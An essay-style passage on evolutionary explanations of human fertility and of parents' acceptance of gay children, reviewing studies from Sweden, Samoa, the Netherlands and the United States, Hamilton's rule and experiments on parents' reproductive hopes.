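Both studies compare people who differ in more than family size. Parents who have many children may also pass on good health or a liking for family life, which could hide some of the harm that an extra sibling does. We therefore can't conclude that any particular Swedish couple would have had more descendants with a sixth child. The cohort also comes from one part of Sweden, which has a generous welfare state, and a future famine might favour small, rich families in a way that no one could have seen by 2009. Even so, it is hard to believe that the best family size was two given such a steady rise in descendants, and Goodman and colleagues found no sign of the delayed benefit on which the defence depends.

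### Where behaviour does track fitness

Behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour suits an animal's surroundings, have better evidence from societies that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming. Hadza children in Tanzania and !Kung children differ in how much food they collect. Kaplan and colleagues cite research that attributes this to how easy it is to get food nearby and how dangerous it is to look for it. !Kung parents consciously weigh the risks. Among the Kipsigis of Kenya, a groom's family pays for a bride in livestock. Kaplan and Lancaster report that families pay more for girls who mature early, and that these girls have more surviving children over their lives.

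Choices that look wasteful sometimes suit fitness fairly well. Herders in the dry north of Kenya keep camels as well as goats, although goat herds grow about three times as fast. But a drought can wipe out a household, and later good years can't restore it. In models of the herders' decisions from the late 1980s and early 1990s, a household with a mixed herd had a nearly 70% chance of lasting in the long run, compared with 0.4% for one that kept only goats.

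Wealth and family size also tend to go together in such societies, although *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that this is far from universal. There are signs that this pattern changes wherever people have wealth to pass on. Kaplan and Lancaster think that some herders marry fewer wives than they could afford so that each child will inherit more, which may leave the herders with fewer descendants than they could have had.

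Kaplan's explanation of modern fertility starts from this difference. Hunter-gatherers store nearly all their wealth in their bodies, as food they have eaten. A well-fed woman conceives more easily, so extra wealth leads to more children without anyone planning it. Money in a bank doesn't have this effect. People still want to do well and to equip their children to do well, and in an economy that rewards education, these desires lead them to study longer, start families later and have fewer children. On this account, desires that used to raise fitness now lower it, which is a case of evolutionary mismatch.

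If Kaplan is right, the behaviour claim may have been roughly true of our ancestors. But mismatch explains why the claim is false of people in rich countries now, so it can't also defend the claim. Most behavioural ecologists seem to accept this. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* says they have generally assumed that people in industrial societies are unlikely to maximise fitness, and that this may be partly why they have studied such people less.

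In the Swedish data, fitness kept rising with family size, so nearly everyone had too few children to maximise their fitness. This counts against the view that people maximise on average, with mistakes in both directions. If that view were right, couples with mid-sized families would have had the highest fitness, and those with six children would have done about as badly as the childless.

### Why counting children is a poor test of adaptation

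Natural selection could have shaped the desires of people in rich countries even if they don't maximise their fitness. As Symons (1990) explains in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, an adaptation is a trait that spread in the past because of what it did for the people who had it, regardless of how many children people with that trait have today.

Symons gives several examples. The lens of the eye focuses light on the retina, and its structure is enough to show that selection designed it to do this. Finding out whether people with good eyesight have larger families would add nothing. Fever may be an adaptation for fighting infection, yet the people with the highest fevers might have the fewest children, because they are the most seriously ill. A trait could also correlate with large families for reasons unrelated to why it evolved, or because a third factor causes both. And a benefit too small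 for researchers to detect could still have determined which trait spread over thousands of generations.

Symons also describes the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, about half of whose men smoke tobacco or cannabis. Some walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back, having earned enough to smoke for half a day. Smoking damages their health and keeps them poor, and poor men are less likely to find wives. Like Tooby and Cosmides in their discussion of the kibbutz, he sees no reason to look for a hidden benefit, and thinks it more useful to find out what the drugs do to the brain.

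The same year, the zoologist Richard Alexander defended the study of present behaviour in *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*. He argues that selection acts on the mechanisms of the mind only through what they make people do, so researchers must look at behaviour and its effects before they can work out what any mechanism is for. He also thinks that people may weigh reproductive gains and losses without knowing it. They might sincerely deny that they care about reproduction, for example, yet pursue status because it leads to power, power to wealth, and wealth to the means of raising children. He believes that conditions have changed less than critics assume, because other people were the most important part of our ancestors' surroundings.

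Alexander is right that nobody could guess what fever is for without watching sick animals, but this doesn't make the number of children a good measure of adaptation. His account of status has a different problem, which is that families in Sweden gained status over several generations without gaining descendants. If people were unconsciously weighing the reproductive benefits of status, they should have stopped giving up so much for it. They may simply want status, as people want sugar, without weighing its effect on reproduction.

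Symons's objection therefore gives a reason not to count the evidence on fertility against the origin claim, but that evidence still bears on the behaviour claim, because counting descendants is the right way to test it.

### Wanting children without maximising them

People can care about having children without maximising their number of descendants. Nate Soares, who writes mainly about AI, says that people regularly trade fitness off against other things they value, and that many also care a great deal about having children.

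To illustrate the first point, he imagines an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with something that provides the same fitness benefit more efficiently. In case potential mates would find you dull without it, the offer includes just enough extra charm to compensate. Someone who wanted only to maximise fitness would accept. Most people would refuse, but that doesn't show they are indifferent to children, since a devoted mother of five might refuse too.

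Soares considers the reply that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase a person's fitness, because selection would already have made it. This is plausible for the conditions our ancestors lived in, but much less plausible now, when a strong urge to donate to sperm banks could multiply a man's descendants many times over.

Birth rates can also make people look less interested in children than they are. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, those who had not finished high school had 2.77 children on average, and those with graduate degrees had 1.43. Kaplan and colleagues propose that most of the educated women who had fewer than two children had not intended to have so few. They spent years on training and on finding a suitable partner, and some then found it too late to have the children they had planned.

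Even the families people planned were small, however. Someone trying only to maximise their descendants would keep having children for as long as another child meant more descendants. A couple might go through years of fertility treatment to have a first child, but prefer to spend money on their home than to have a third. They are not indifferent to having children, but their desire for more weakens once they have two, even though a third child would add about as much to their fitness as the second did.

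### Does selection now favour a wish for children?

Before reliable contraception, people who enjoyed sex and loved their babies once they were born would usually have children whether or not they had wanted any. Now, whether a couple have children depends much more on whether they want them. Fertility treatment also makes this desire matter more by helping some people who badly want children to have them despite poor fertility. If differences in how much people want children are partly inherited, and people who want more children have more, the desire for children should become more common.

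Breeders use a simple equation to predict how fast a trait will change:

R = h² × S

S is the difference between the parents' average for a trait, counting each parent once per child, and the average for their whole generation. The heritability, h², is roughly the share of the differences between people in that trait that comes from genes they can pass on, and R is the change in the average from one generation to the next. As an invented example, if the trait is the number of children people want, S is 0.3 and h² is 0.2, then the average rises by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 children per generation. At that rate it would take about 17 generations, or more than 400 years, to rise by one child. This suggests that changes in education or housing could easily hide the effect of selection for a long time.

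There is some evidence that family size runs in families for genetic reasons. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers find genetic link between number of children and grandchildren produced*, describes a University of Queensland study of twins born between 1915 and 1929. The study found a genetic link between how many children people had and how many children those children had. Goodman and colleagues' results indicate that people with larger families leave more descendants in the long run. Together, these findings make it likely that selection now favours any inherited traits that lead people to have more children.

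Genes could plausibly increase family size by making people want children more, but neither study measured what people wanted. Genes might also do so by improving health, by making people marry young, or by making them careless about contraception. Any of these could contribute to one of the field's most consistent findings, that selection favours having a first child earlier. Nobody yet knows how much of the genetic effect, if any, comes from wanting children more.

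A wish for children can spread without being a wish to maximise descendants. In a country where the average is 1.6 children, a couple who have the three children they want will help to spread an inherited desire for three, even though neither of them wants a fourth.

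## Five explanations of a parent's acceptance of a gay child

Acceptance here means giving a gay, lesbian or bisexual child no less affection and support because of the child's orientation. A mother can do this and still be sad about the grandchildren she had imagined. People in rich countries leave fewer descendants than they could, so accepting a gay child may be another thing they do that adds nothing to their fitness, but it might also raise their fitness.

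Suppose a mother has a gay son, whom she accepts, and a younger daughter who isn't married yet. There are at least five explanations for her acceptance.

She may accept her son because she wants descendants and expects acceptance to bring her more of them. This descendants explanation is the only one of the five that fits the motive claim. Her son may have children himself. According to Pew Research Center's *Same-Sex Parents Raising Kids*, a majority of same-sex parents have biological children, often through assisted reproduction or from an earlier relationship with someone of the other sex. She can't infer from this how likely he is to become a parent, because it describes only people who already are parents. He may also help his sister raise her children.

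According to the love explanation, the mother accepts her gay son because she wants him to be well for his own sake. Selection may have favoured parental love because it helped children survive and reproduce, but that love needn't depend on whether a particular child does so. *Thou Art Godshatter* points out that sex is pleasant even when it can't lead to a baby, and parental love may work the same way. Making love depend on a child's orientation would have saved our ancestors little effort, since parents seldom learn it before adolescence, when they have already done most of the work of raising the child.

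Or she may have learned from her friends or her church to believe that it is wrong to treat a child worse for being gay. This is the moral explanation. A mother with different friends might have learned the opposite.

The practical explanation is that acceptance serves some other end. A mother may want her son to keep visiting, hope that he will look after her in old age, or fear what people would say if she threw him out. These motives are selfish, but they don't support the motive claim, because a woman of seventy who wants someone to drive her to the hospital isn't trying to have descendants.

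Finally, selection may have been too weak to shape how parents react to gay children. To explain why same-sex attraction is fairly common, *The evolution of same-sex attractions* (Apostolou, 2016) proposes that our ancestors' parents and partners exerted only weak selection on sexual orientation itself. This is a separate claim, but the two could both be true. If gay children usually married and had children anyway, neither their orientation nor their parents' opinion of it would have much affected the number of grandchildren.

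### Which explanations are compatible

Several of these explanations can be true of the same mother. She can love her son, think it wrong to mistreat gay people, and look forward to his visits. How a loving parent acts often depends on moral beliefs too, because a parent can love a child without knowing what is good for him. A father who loves his son but has come to believe that gay men lead miserable lives may press him to marry a woman for his own good. If the father later learns he was wrong, he may become more accepting without loving his son any more than before.

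The descendants explanation is compatible with the others only if grandchildren are one of several things the mother wants. If she ultimately wants only descendants, as the motive claim requires, then she doesn't love her son for his own sake, and she values his company only for what it contributes to reproduction.

The weak-selection explanation is about evolutionary history rather than the mother's mind, so it is compatible with explanations based on love, morality or practical motives. Selection could have strongly favoured parental love in general without shaping parents' reactions to gay children in particular. The weak-selection explanation does conflict with the suggestion that ancestors who accepted gay children, or those who rejected them, left enough extra descendants for that reaction to spread.

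### Counting grandchildren

To find out whether acceptance raises the mother's fitness, we need a version of Hamilton's rule for acts that affect several relatives at once. *Family ties* gives one, in which selection favours an act if

Σ r × b > c

where the sum covers every relative her act affects, and r, b and c are relatedness, benefit and cost as before. If she is too old to have more children, c is roughly zero. All her biological grandchildren are related to her by 1/4, whichever of her children they come from, so she can simply count them.

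Suppose a mother who rejects her gay son tells him that he must marry a woman or lose the family's support. The numbers here are invented. If she accepts him, he has 0.3 children on average, and his help allows his sister to raise 0.4 more than she otherwise would. If she rejects him and he gives in, he has 2.5 children and no time to help his sister. If she rejects him and he refuses to marry, he leaves and gives his sister no help. He still has 0.3 children on average, and they count towards his mother's fitness even if she never meets them.

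| Invented case | Grandchildren if she accepts | Grandchildren if she rejects | Better for her fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure works one time in ten | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.52 | Accepting |
| Pressure works half the time | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 1.40 | Rejecting |
| Pressure works half the time, but with her money he could pay for surrogacy and have 1.2 children | 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.60 | 1.40 | Accepting |
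| Pressure works one time in ten, but the scandal of accepting him harms his sister's marriage prospects and costs her 0.5 children | 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.52 | Rejecting |

The first two cases differ only in how often pressure works. If it works with probability q, rejection gives her 0.3 + 2.2q grandchildren, which is more than 0.7 when q is above about 18%.

Pressure may often have worked in the past. Apostolou (2011), in *Parent-offspring conflict over mating*, says arranged marriage is the most common kind across human societies. *Interfamily conflict, reproductive success, and the evolution of male homosexuality* (2013) suggests that a gay man in a society with arranged marriage would probably have had a wife chosen for him and had children. It also suggests that a younger brother who stays childless leaves more resources for his older brothers' families. A mother with a small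 farm and several sons might therefore have more grandchildren if she didn't pressure the youngest to marry.

The weak-selection explanation is plausible, mainly because the best reaction to a gay child probably kept changing rather than because few parents had gay children. If one mother in ten has a gay child, mothers have four grandchildren on average, and the better reaction adds 0.18 grandchildren, as in the first case, then a disposition to react in the better way would raise fitness by 4.5% among mothers of gay children and by 0.45% among mothers in general. In the simple model where a liking for better food took 48 generations to spread from 1% of the population to half, this disposition would take about 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years. Selection can work with an advantage that small if it is steady. But acceptance would have to remain the better course for most of that time, and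 marriage customs probably changed too much for that.

### Uncles in Samoa

The 0.4 extra children that the son helps his sister raise are based on an old idea in biology, the kin-help hypothesis. Gay men have fewer children on average, so biologists have wondered why genes that make same-sex attraction more likely don't disappear. According to *On the evolutionary origins of differences in sexual preferences*, one of the earliest answers was that gay people help their relatives raise children, and so pass on the genes they share.

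The best evidence for it comes from Samoa, where Paul Vasey, Doug VanderLaan and their colleagues have studied fa'afafine, males who are attracted to men. Most fa'afafine are feminine and have a recognised social role of their own. *Kin selection and male androphilia in Samoan fa'afafine* (Vasey, Pocock and VanderLaan, 2007) found that fa'afafine reported being more willing than straight men to help their nieces and nephews, but gave their relatives no more money. Later studies repeated the finding about willingness, and one found that fa'afafine did give more money to their nieces, according to the University of Lethbridge's *The Evolution of Male Androphilia*. Childlessness doesn't explain the difference, because fa'afafine were also more willing to help than childless straight men. A general fondness for children doesn't seem to explain it either. In a study described in the Association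 for Psychological Science's *Study Reveals Potential Evolutionary Role for Same-Sex Attraction*, willingness to help nieces and nephews was much less closely linked to willingness to help children in general among fa'afafine than among women and straight men.

However, the hypothesis requires many extra surviving nieces and nephews, and willingness to help doesn't show that they exist. The Association for Psychological Science says that each fa'afafine would have to be what Vasey calls a "super uncle", making possible two nieces or nephews who would not otherwise have existed. By Hamilton's rule, those two make up for only one missing child, so a man who would otherwise have had four children would need to add eight nieces and nephews.

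Researchers have found no similar pattern in the United States, Canada, Britain or Japan. *Fecundity of Paternal and Maternal Non-Parental Female Relatives* cites Bobrow and Bailey's finding that gay men in the United States didn't give their close relatives enough support to make a significant difference to inclusive fitness. According to the University of Lethbridge, individualism and homophobia may suppress such help in industrialised countries, and even the Samoan results don't yet justify strong conclusions. Camperio Ciani's 2026 review of the field, *The motivational architecture of sexual orientation across development and evolutionary persistence*, concludes that social institutions can affect how much people help their kin, but doesn't conclude that this is a universal reason why same-sex attraction persists.

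The kin-help hypothesis says that a gay man's help to his relatives makes up for the children he doesn't have. But the mother's son is already gay, so accepting him can raise her fitness even if his help makes up for only a small part of this loss. The benefit depends on how much more an accepted son helps than a rejected one. The Samoan studies don't measure this difference, because they compare fa'afafine with women and straight men. If homophobia does suppress help, the difference could be large, and parents who disown a gay son lose help he would have given their grandchildren.

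Another hypothesis is that the genes persist because they make female relatives more fertile. Camperio Ciani describes an Italian study in which the mothers of 98 gay men had 2.69 children on average and the mothers of 100 straight men had 2.32. A much larger Czech study found almost no difference, with averages of 2.20 and 2.15 respectively. Even if the Italian result is right, it doesn't explain why a mother would accept her gay son, because she would have the extra children whatever she thought of him.

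### What suits a parent and what suits a child

The biologist Robert Trivers argued in 1974 that selection can favour different things in parents and in their children. A mother is equally related to all her grandchildren, but her son is related by 1/2 to his own children and by only 1/4 to his sister's. Suppose he gave up two children of his own to help his sister raise three more. His mother would gain one grandchild, but his own inclusive fitness would fall by 1/4 (3 × 1/4 − 2 × 1/2 = −1/4). In general, if he gives up C children to help his sister raise B more, his mother gains whenever B is greater than C, but he gains only if B is more than twice C.

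Trivers also suggested that parents might manipulate a child into becoming a gay helper, according to *On the evolutionary origins of differences in sexual preferences*. A mother who succeeded would have good reason to accept her gay child. *Parent offspring conflict and manipulation* recounts Richard Alexander's argument, made the same year, that parents would win conflicts with their offspring.

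But the theory can also give parents a reason to reject a gay child. Apostolou imagines a father who uses his daughter's marriage to make an alliance that benefits his nephew. The father is related to the nephew by 1/4, but the daughter, his cousin, is related to him by only 1/8. The alliance therefore adds twice as much to the father's fitness as to hers, so he may press her to marry when she would do better to refuse. He could press a gay son to marry for the same reason.

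Apostolou tested a different prediction of the theory by asking 335 British parents what they would want in a husband or wife for themselves and for their children. They cared more about good looks when choosing for themselves and more about family background when choosing for their children. This fits the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people spend more time looking at their own spouse than at their child's.

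The theory of parent-offspring conflict can explain both a mother who is happy for her gay son to stay single and a father who forces his gay son to marry. In *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, Godfray (1995) reports widespread dissatisfaction that the theory had yielded few testable predictions, though he was more hopeful about newer models that predict how a conflict will end.

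A sceptic who chooses the numbers after learning how a parent reacted can always make the reaction seem good for fitness. The sceptic can say that a mother who accepts her son gains a helpful uncle for the family, or that one who throws him out is protecting his sister's marriage prospects. To explain anything, the sceptic has to estimate the numbers before seeing what parents do. Someone who used the numbers in the first two cases would have to predict that parents reject gay sons where pressure works more than 18% of the time and accept them elsewhere. If researchers then found a region where pressure works 10% of the time and most parents reject their gay sons, the prediction would be wrong.

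Even a successful prediction would support only the behaviour claim. Parents might do what is best for their fitness because of local custom, or because they love their children and want them to have what people around them consider a good life.

### What each explanation predicts

We can learn more about parents' motives by applying the broken-link test to five situations in which only their hopes of descendants change.

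Infertility is a useful comparison because an infertile straight child gives a parent no more descendants than a gay child who doesn't have children. A parent who wants only descendants should treat the two alike if they help their relatives equally. Adoption is also a useful comparison because adopted grandchildren give the parent the ordinary pleasures of being a grandparent without adding to the parent's fitness. A parent who wants only genetic descendants should be slightly worried by a son's plan to adopt, because he will have less time to help his nieces.

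A parent who wants a few grandchildren and already has many can be less concerned about a son being gay. But a parent who wants as many descendants as possible should care just as much as before, because the eleventh grandchild adds as much to fitness as the first. If the son has nieces and nephews to help, such a parent may even have more reason to stay on good terms with him.

An adopted, unrelated child's sexual orientation doesn't affect how many genetic descendants the parent will have. If adoptive parents are just as upset to learn that a child is gay, the loss of genetic descendants can't be the reason for their reaction. They could still be acting on an inherited disposition, because a disposition that evolved in people raising their own children may also affect people raising someone else's. The adoption case is therefore better evidence about the motive claim than about the origin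 claim.

The table shows how each explanation would expect the parent's affection and support to change.

| Situation | Descendants | Love | Moral belief | Practical ends | Weak selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child is straight but infertile | Falls as much as for a gay child with the same prospects | No change | No change, unless the parent disapproves of childlessness | No change, unless childlessness embarrasses the parent | No prediction |
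| A gay child plans to adopt | No higher than if the child had no children | No change | Depends on what the parent believes about gay couples adopting | May rise if the parent enjoys having grandchildren around | No inherited response |
| The parent has many other grandchildren | No fall if the parent wants as many as possible | No change | No change | May fall, because others can provide company and care | No inherited response |
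| The parent is adoptive | Orientation makes no difference | Orientation makes no difference | Same as for a biological parent with the same beliefs | Same as for a biological parent with the same needs | No inherited response |
| The parent learns that a gay child will never reproduce | Falls, unless the child helps relatives | No change | No change | No change, unless the parent was counting on grandchildren | No inherited response |

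The weak-selection explanation predicts that parents' reactions will vary with upbringing and local custom, with no underlying inherited pattern of acceptance or rejection. It implies little about these situations because it does not specify the parent's motives.

The best single test would compare parents' support for four groups of children: gay and straight children who expect to have biological children, and gay and straight children who never will. If parents want only descendants, their support should depend on whether the child will reproduce, not on orientation. If support depends on a learned moral belief, parents who disapprove of homosexuality should support gay children less than straight ones, whether or not the child will reproduce. If parents love their children for their own sake and think no worse of gay people, neither orientation nor reproduction should affect their support.

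The children in this comparison should have no brothers or sisters, so that the parents can't be hoping for help with raising nieces and nephews. They should also not want children of their own, because a loving parent will be sad for a daughter who wants a baby and can't have one. The researchers should record what parents do over several years, such as how often they visit and how much money they give, rather than how they feel on the day they hear the news.

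This comparison would not separate love from practical motives, since a childless son can still drive his mother to the hospital. To separate them, researchers could study parents whose children are too ill to help them in return.

Researchers cannot randomly assign orientation or infertility to children, but they can change what parents believe about a gay child's chances of having children. In two experiments described in *Parents' Reproductive Concerns and Negativity Toward Their Child* (2024), parents became more favourable towards having a gay child after reading about ways for same-sex couples to have children. The parents may have been thinking of their own descendants, or relieved that a gay child could still have a family.

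## What studies of parents have found

The most direct evidence on whether hopes of grandchildren affect parents' attitudes comes from Danielle DelPriore, Olivia Ronan and Pamela Lantz (2024), the psychologists who ran the two experiments on information about same-sex couples having children. They first surveyed 192 mothers and 194 fathers, all straight and with children under six.

### Fertility treatment and tomatoes

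*Parents' concerns about future reproduction shape their reactions* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2024) describes how researchers surveyed parents. Five statements measured how much parents cared about their children having children, for example whether they would be disappointed if a child chose not to. Parents answered three questions about how likely a gay, lesbian or bisexual person was to have a biological child. They also rated four negative statements about having a gay child and answered nine questions about how they would react if their own child came out.

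Parents who cared more about grandchildren had more negative views about having a gay child. The most negative of all were those who also doubted that gay people could have children. We would expect this pattern if the parents' attitudes came partly from a desire combined with a belief, as instrumental values do in Yudkowsky's model. Suppose a parent gives a grandchild a utility of w, and thinks the chance of having one is p if the child is straight and q if the child is gay. Learning that the child is gay then costs the parent

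w × (p − q)

If a parent gives a grandchild a utility of 10 (w), and thinks that a straight child has a 0.8 chance of having children (p) and a gay child a 0.2 chance (q), the parent's expected utility is 6 lower when their child is gay. For a parent with the same beliefs who gives a grandchild a utility of only 2, it is 1.2 lower. A parent who thinks that gay and straight children are equally likely to have children loses nothing, however much they want grandchildren.

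A survey can't show that the desire and the belief caused the attitude. Some religious communities encourage large families and also disapprove of homosexuality, so a father who grew up in one might want grandchildren and dislike the idea of a gay son for separate reasons.

The experiments avoid this problem by changing the belief. In the first, researchers randomly gave 327 mothers one of two articles. One described treatments such as artificial insemination and IVF, and emphasised how easily same-sex couples could get them. The other was about genetically modified tomatoes. Mothers who read about fertility treatment were more positive about having a gay child than the others. The second experiment, with 279 fathers, had the same result, and those who read about fertility treatment also expected to react less negatively if their child came out.

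Samples of this size could miss small effects. If half of the 327 mothers read each article, the two groups' averages would have to differ by at least about 0.22 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual level in a simple comparison. For the fathers, the minimum is about 0.24. With a difference of 0.22, about 59% of the mothers who read about fertility treatment would be more favourable than the average mother who read about tomatoes, compared with 50% if the article made no difference. An effect near this minimum would be worth knowing about, but most of the variation in parents' attitudes would have other causes.

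DelPriore and her colleagues also used a mediation analysis to test whether the article worked by changing what parents believed about gay people's chances of having children. This kind of analysis divides the effect of the article into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here a is how much the article raises parents' optimism about those chances, and b is how much more favourable parents' attitudes are for each extra point of optimism, among parents who read the same article. In an invented example, the article raises optimism by 0.8 points and each point goes with attitudes 0.3 points more favourable, so a × b is 0.24. If the article improves attitudes by 0.3 points in total, optimism accounts for most of that improvement.

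In both experiments, greater optimism statistically accounted for the better attitudes. But the researchers randomly assigned the articles, not the optimism. A mother with several gay friends, for example, may already know that gay people can have children, and may also be happy at the thought of a gay son. Mothers like her would strengthen the association between optimism and attitudes even if optimism had no effect on attitudes. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the article changed attitudes, but weaker evidence about how it did so.

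### Why the article might have worked

The simplest interpretation is that many parents want grandchildren, and were relieved to read that a gay child could provide them. If so, their attitude depended on reproductive hopes, but this would not show that they wanted only descendants, or even that they cared about genetic relatedness. In an interview reported in *I've Redeemed Myself by Being a 1950s 'Housewife'*, which concerns British lesbian couples and their own parents, a woman called Nina recalls that when she told her mother she was gay, her mother took this to mean she would never have children. Grandparents can devote a lot of time and affection to a grandchild, who can also carry the family's hopes for the future. A woman may look forward to all of that without thinking about her genes, and an adopted grandchild could provide much of it.

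Parents may also have been thinking of the child's happiness. Someone who has found raising children the best part of life might worry that a gay son will miss it. Reading about fertility treatment would make this parent more optimistic, and the parent would value grandchildren because the son would enjoy raising them.

Alternatively, the article may have made gay people's lives seem more ordinary. The tomato article controls for having read something, but it presumably did not lead readers to picture two women preparing for a baby. In support of this interpretation, parents who read about fertility treatment also became more favourable towards lesbian, gay and bisexual people in general, even though a stranger's sexuality does not affect their own chances of having grandchildren. A defender of the grandchildren interpretation could reply that people who feel better about having a gay child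 will also feel better about gay people in general. This is possible, but someone who had simply become more comfortable with gay people would give the same answers.

The wording of the questions also matters. One negative statement was that the parent would prefer a child not to be gay because the child couldn't get married. A mother who had just read about same-sex couples starting families might disagree because the article had reminded her that they can marry. Some parents may also have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

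The formula for the parent's loss suggests a way to tell these interpretations apart. The article should have the largest effect on parents who most want grandchildren if it works by offering hope of them, but about the same effect on parents who don't care about having grandchildren if it works by making gay people seem familiar.

All of these parents were imagining something that might happen ten or twenty years later, and for most of them never will. A father could also prefer a straight son and still accept a gay one.

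### Mothers and daughters

An earlier paper from DelPriore's group, *Parental Negativity Toward Offspring's Minority Sexual Orientation Disclosures* (2023), asked people how their parents had reacted when they came out. Its three studies had 493 participants in total. The researchers reasoned that if parents react badly because they expect to lose descendants, their reactions should vary with the size of the expected loss. They compared mothers with fathers, lesbian and gay children with bisexual ones, and parents with different numbers of children.

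The results partly supported the theory for daughters. Daughters reported worse reactions from their mothers than from their fathers, especially if they had come out as lesbian rather than bisexual. This makes some evolutionary sense. A mother can be sure that her daughter's children are her genetic grandchildren, while a father has to trust that he is the daughter's father. A bisexual daughter may also be more likely than a lesbian daughter to have children with a man.

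For sons, none of the factors the researchers examined made a difference. Parents reacted no worse to gay sons than to bisexual sons, mothers reacted no worse than fathers, and parents with few children reacted no worse than parents with many. This is hard to reconcile with the theory, since a gay son who has no children leaves his parents with fewer descendants, just as a childless lesbian daughter does. The finding that family size made no difference is easier to reconcile, because a parent who wants as many descendants as possible has no reason to mind less when there are other children.

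Apostolou found a different pattern when he tested his idea that ancestral parents exerted only weak selection on orientation. In two studies, parents were less distressed by same-sex attraction in their daughters than in their sons, and their distress grew with the strength of the attraction. This second finding fits a concern about grandchildren, because someone attracted mostly to the other sex is more likely to have children. But it would also fit a dislike of homosexuality unrelated to grandchildren, since a parent with that dislike would probably mind weak same-sex attraction less than strong.

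The difference between sons and daughters also has a rival explanation. According to van de Rozenberg, Kroes and colleagues (2023), in *Same-Sex Kissing and Having a Gay or Lesbian Child*, people generally have more negative attitudes towards gay men than towards lesbians. Parents who share those attitudes will mind more about a gay son, whatever they think about his chances of having children. The paper also describes research in which parents, especially fathers, worried that boys who played with Barbies might be gay, while many parents encouraged girls to play football.

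Their own study is unusual because they watched parents instead of relying only on questionnaires. They observed 199 Dutch families with teenagers aged 14 to 18 as parents and children discussed short stories about a young person coming out. Parents showed more discomfort when talking to a child of their own sex, regardless of whether the story was about a boy or a girl. A wish for descendants does not easily explain why a father would be more uncomfortable with his son than with his daughter, particularly during a story about a girl. The researchers had expected a pattern like this because parents tend to identify more with a child of their own sex. That could also explain why daughters in the American research reported worse reactions from their mothers, but then sons should have reported worse reactions from their fathers, and they didn't.

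People who accept gay men and lesbians in national polls are often less comfortable with having a gay child. A wish for grandchildren may explain part of this gap, but some of the discomfort must have another source. Van de Rozenberg and colleagues note that people are also less comfortable with seeing two men or two women kiss in public, which can't reduce the number of descendants a passer-by has.

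Conley's *Learning About a Child's Gay or Lesbian Sexual Orientation* examined three other worries that parents have when they learn that a child is gay: what society would think of the parents, whether people they loved would reject them, and whether the child would be safe and well. How much parents worried depended partly on how aware they were of the stigma of being gay. Under the five explanations of acceptance, the first two worries are practical and the third is what we would expect of a loving parent. A parent can have all three and also be sad about possibly not having grandchildren, so Conley's results don't rule out the theory that DelPriore tested, but they do show that a parent's distress at the news is poor evidence of a frustrated desire for descendants.

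### Gallup and Archer

An older evolutionary theory concerned hostility to gay people in general. The psychologist Gordon Gallup, who had first proposed it with Susan Suarez in 1983, debated it with the British psychologist John Archer in the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* in 1995 and 1996. Jesse Bering, a psychologist who found the theory persuasive, recounts the exchange in Scientific American's *Natural homophobes?*

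Gallup assumed that contact with gay adults could influence a child's developing orientation. If so, he argued, parents who worried about such contact would have left more descendants than parents who didn't, so selection would have favoured the worry. He predicted that people would be most uncomfortable with gay people whose jobs involved contact with children.

In the first of four surveys, 167 straight undergraduates rated how comfortable they would be with gay people in nine occupations. They were less comfortable with those who would spend more time with children, such as teachers and school bus drivers, than with mechanics or bank tellers. The second survey found a similar difference between kinds of doctor. In the third, students imagined that their child had been invited to stay overnight with a friend who had a gay parent. On a scale from 1 (not at all upset) to 4 (very upset), men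 averaged 3.3 when they imagined an eight-year-old son and a gay father, and 2.3 when the son was 21. The fourth survey covered nearly 200 people from around Albany, New York. Parents had more negative attitudes toward gay people than people without children did, and fathers of young children had the most negative.

Archer objected that Gallup was too ready to treat a familiar modern attitude as an adaptation. He also disputed the assumption that adults can influence a child's sexual orientation. The best predictor of an adult's orientation, he argued, is whether the person behaved in ways untypical of their sex in early childhood, which gives little reason to think that adults bring it about later. Archer thought that people had learned hostile stereotypes from the media, and that a general suspicion of outsiders made them receptive. Gallup replied that a suspicion of outsiders couldn't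 explain why students minded a gay teacher more than a gay construction worker.

That reply answers the explanation based on a general suspicion of outsiders, but not the one based on stereotypes. Students who had picked up the belief that gay adults influence children would mind a gay teacher more than a gay construction worker, and would worry more about an eight-year-old than a 21-year-old. Gallup's surveys show that many people held this belief in the 1980s and 1990s, but the surveys can't show that it was inherited.

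The evidence does not support the assumption that contact with gay adults makes children gay. Children of same-sex couples have far more of this contact than most children do, and PsyPost reports a study from 2022 in which most of them identified as heterosexual. This matters to Gallup's theory because selection could have favoured keeping children away from gay adults only if doing so produced more grandchildren. If contact makes no difference to children's sexual orientation, parents who kept their children away had no more grandchildren as a result.

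Even if Gallup had been right about the history, that would not have justified anyone's hostility. Scientific American's *Homophobia Phobia* quotes the psychologist Stephen Clark, who in 2006 accused Gallup of suggesting that the history did justify it. DelPriore's theory does not depend on Gallup's assumption, because it requires only that parents expect fewer grandchildren from a gay child.

### Months and years after the news

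*The Worst Part Was Coming Back Home and Feeling Like Crying* summarises American research in which about a third of young people got a positive reaction when they came out to their parents and a third got a negative one. The remaining third still hadn't told one or both parents by their late teens or early twenties. Parents tended to become slightly more open after their initial reaction.

Richter, Lindahl and Malik's *Examining ethnic differences in parental rejection of LGB youth sexual identity* puts the share of young people who experience some degree of rejection higher, at more than 70%. The two estimates needn't conflict. A mother who hugs her daughter and then asks her not to tell her grandmother has been both supportive and rejecting, and researchers may count her as either. Young people also choose whom to tell, so if those with the most hostile parents keep quiet, studies of disclosures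 will make parents in general look more accepting than they are.

Parents can be slow to adjust. ZME Science describes a survey by the psychologist David Huebner in which parents who had known about a child's sexual orientation for two years answered much like parents who had just found out. Most parents eventually adapted, including many who had been very shocked. Comparing different parents this way can be misleading, because those who adjust quickly may have less reason to answer a survey two years later.

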